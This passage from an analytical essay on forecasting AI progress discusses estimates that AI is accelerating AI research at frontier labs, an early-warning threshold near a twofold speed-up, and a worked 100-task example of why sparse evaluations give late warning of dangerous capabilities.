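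The survey figure is doubtful too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what "productivity" meant, since one natural reading is that the gain was equivalent to every technical employee working four hours for each actual hour. METR suspected that employees had overestimated the gain. However, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic models, and if the code was as good and as concise as before, this implies that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa presents this as a personal view that some colleagues at METR don't share.

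By November, METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The dispute then became about a cut-off. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in the private version of the same report Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said that the true figure might exceed it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models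 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks that the company has crossed it, and Mowshowitz objects to the decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross it.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimates. The threshold resembles the old criteria for a vocabulary spurt, which any child whose word learning steadily speeds up will eventually meet. Crossing it is a good reason for a company to take precautions, but the exact date is weak evidence of whether progress changed abruptly.

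Later progress depends on whether the help from AI compounds. If AI doubles the pace once and then has no further effect, three years bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again each year, the same three years bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth. Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation with compounding leads to superintelligence within a year.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Evidence of compounding would arrive late. Anthropic acknowledges that its indicators lag, and forecasters would need several models released after the trend steepens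 to tell steady fast growth from growth that keeps getting faster.

### A test with 100 tasks

A simple example shows why early test results give so little warning. Suppose a model's true chance of success on a dangerous task follows a logistic curve with its midpoint at time 10:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − 10)))

At each time, evaluators try the model once on each of 100 tasks with this same chance of success.

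| Time | Expected passes | Chance of no passes at all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 51% |
| 6 | 2 | 16% |
| 7 | 5 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 12 | Almost 0 |
| 9 | 27 | Almost 0 |
| 10 | 50 | Almost 0 |

The improving model has a 40% chance of passing no tasks in the tests at times 4 and 5. Over those two tests it would pass 0.9 tasks on average, while a second model whose chance of success stays at 0.5% forever would pass 1.0. Evaluators can't tell from these tests which model is improving, although the improving one is only five steps from passing half the tasks.

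Clear evidence appears around time 7, three steps before the midpoint. But the midpoint may be too late a deadline, because an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts at time 6 already has a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

More attempts would make the growth obvious. With 10,000, the evaluators should see about 25 successes at time 4 and 67 at time 5. But they still wouldn't know where the growth will stop, because another curve, with its midpoint at time 7 and a ceiling of 5%, gives about 24 and 60 successes at the same times. The two curves become distinguishable at about time 6, with 180 successes on the first and 134 on the second. By time 10, the success rate is 50% on the first curve and less than 5% on the second.

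### The forecaster's error under each explanation

The same 100-task results could come from different kinds of learner, and the right way to extend them depends on which it is.

| If this is the cause | The likely mistake | The check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The learner itself changes | Extending a flat line past the moment when a new mechanism forms | Frequent checkpoints and repeated runs |
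| A threshold measure hides smooth progress | Treating a score of zero as no progress | Continuous scores, or many attempts at each task |
| The learner works on many items of unequal difficulty | Assuming that the rest will follow at the same rate as the first few | Results for each item |
| Earlier learning speeds up later learning | Extending a constant rate of growth | Tests for a bend, repeated as new models arrive |

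If the learner itself changes, even a continuous score may stay flat until shortly before the ability appears, as it did when the Pythia models learned to copy. The realistic aim is then to notice the change quickly, which a developer can do by testing checkpoints during training instead of waiting for the finished model. Repeated runs of smaller models would give some idea of how much the timing varies with the random seed.

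A threshold measure leads to the opposite mistake because it hides evidence of progress from the forecaster. In the 100-task example, the log-odds of success rise by 1 at every step, so they follow a straight line long before the passes become noticeable. A continuous score can reveal this trend if it tracks the same ability. It can also mislead, for example if a model's plans read more and more like an expert's while one essential step remains wrong.

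Results for each task can show whether a model is improving smoothly on every task or mastering tasks one at a time. The two expected passes at time 6 could come from a model with a 2% chance on every task, or from one that always solves two easy tasks and never solves the other 98. If the evaluators run the test ten times, the first model will pass about 17 different tasks at least once, and the second will pass only the same two. The first model may soon be able to pass the whole set, but to forecast the second model's progress, the forecaster needs to know how hard the remaining tasks are. If many of them are slightly harder than the first two, passes will accelerate as words do in McMurray's simulation, without any change in the learner.

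Leverage causes larger errors in longer-range forecasts. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every year, but a forecaster assumes it doubles once and then stays constant. The forecast is right for the first year, but it is short by two years' worth of progress at the original pace after the second year and by eight after the third. Repeated tests for a bend in the trend would reveal the error, but not what caused the bend. The trend bent in 2024 because of reasoning models, which came from a new training method rather than from a model speeding up its own development. To show leverage, researchers need evidence like METR's about who or what did the work, or a direct comparison of similar projects with and without AI help.

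### How much weight a trend can bear

There is a good case for starting from smooth trends. They use far more data than any single test, and random errors in individual benchmarks partly cancel out. The compute-based ceilings that Zhang and colleagues fitted mostly held up for later models. They can also help detect a new kind of training that raises a ceiling, because more models than expected would score above the fitted one. Claude Opus 4.7, which followed Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old AECI line, so people who had announced a new era after one high score would have had to reconsider. Frank's forecasts for Norwegian children were also better without individual slopes fitted to only a few checklists.

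Even the break in April was small enough that a company that had prepared for the predicted level of general capability half a year early would have been ready for Mythos Preview's score. Most plans for new safeguards or laws need at least that much slack anyway.

Predicting a model's index score is not enough to prepare for the exploits it could produce. Mythos Preview was on trend or a few months ahead, depending on the index, but its cyber abilities were still serious enough to keep it from the public. The trends are also best established for tasks with checkable answers. Dangerous work in biology depends on judgement and on practical steps that take weeks to test, which the measures capture least well. Two of the three smooth trends have changed slope since 2024, and AI-assisted research could plausibly change them again.

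Smooth trends are therefore more useful for deciding when to start preparing than for deciding that a particular model is safe. To decide that a model is safe, a developer needs direct tests that are still hard enough for the model to fail, and a safety margin for capabilities the tests miss. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. It judged that neither had reached CB-2, but gave both stronger safeguards than it gave its weaker models.
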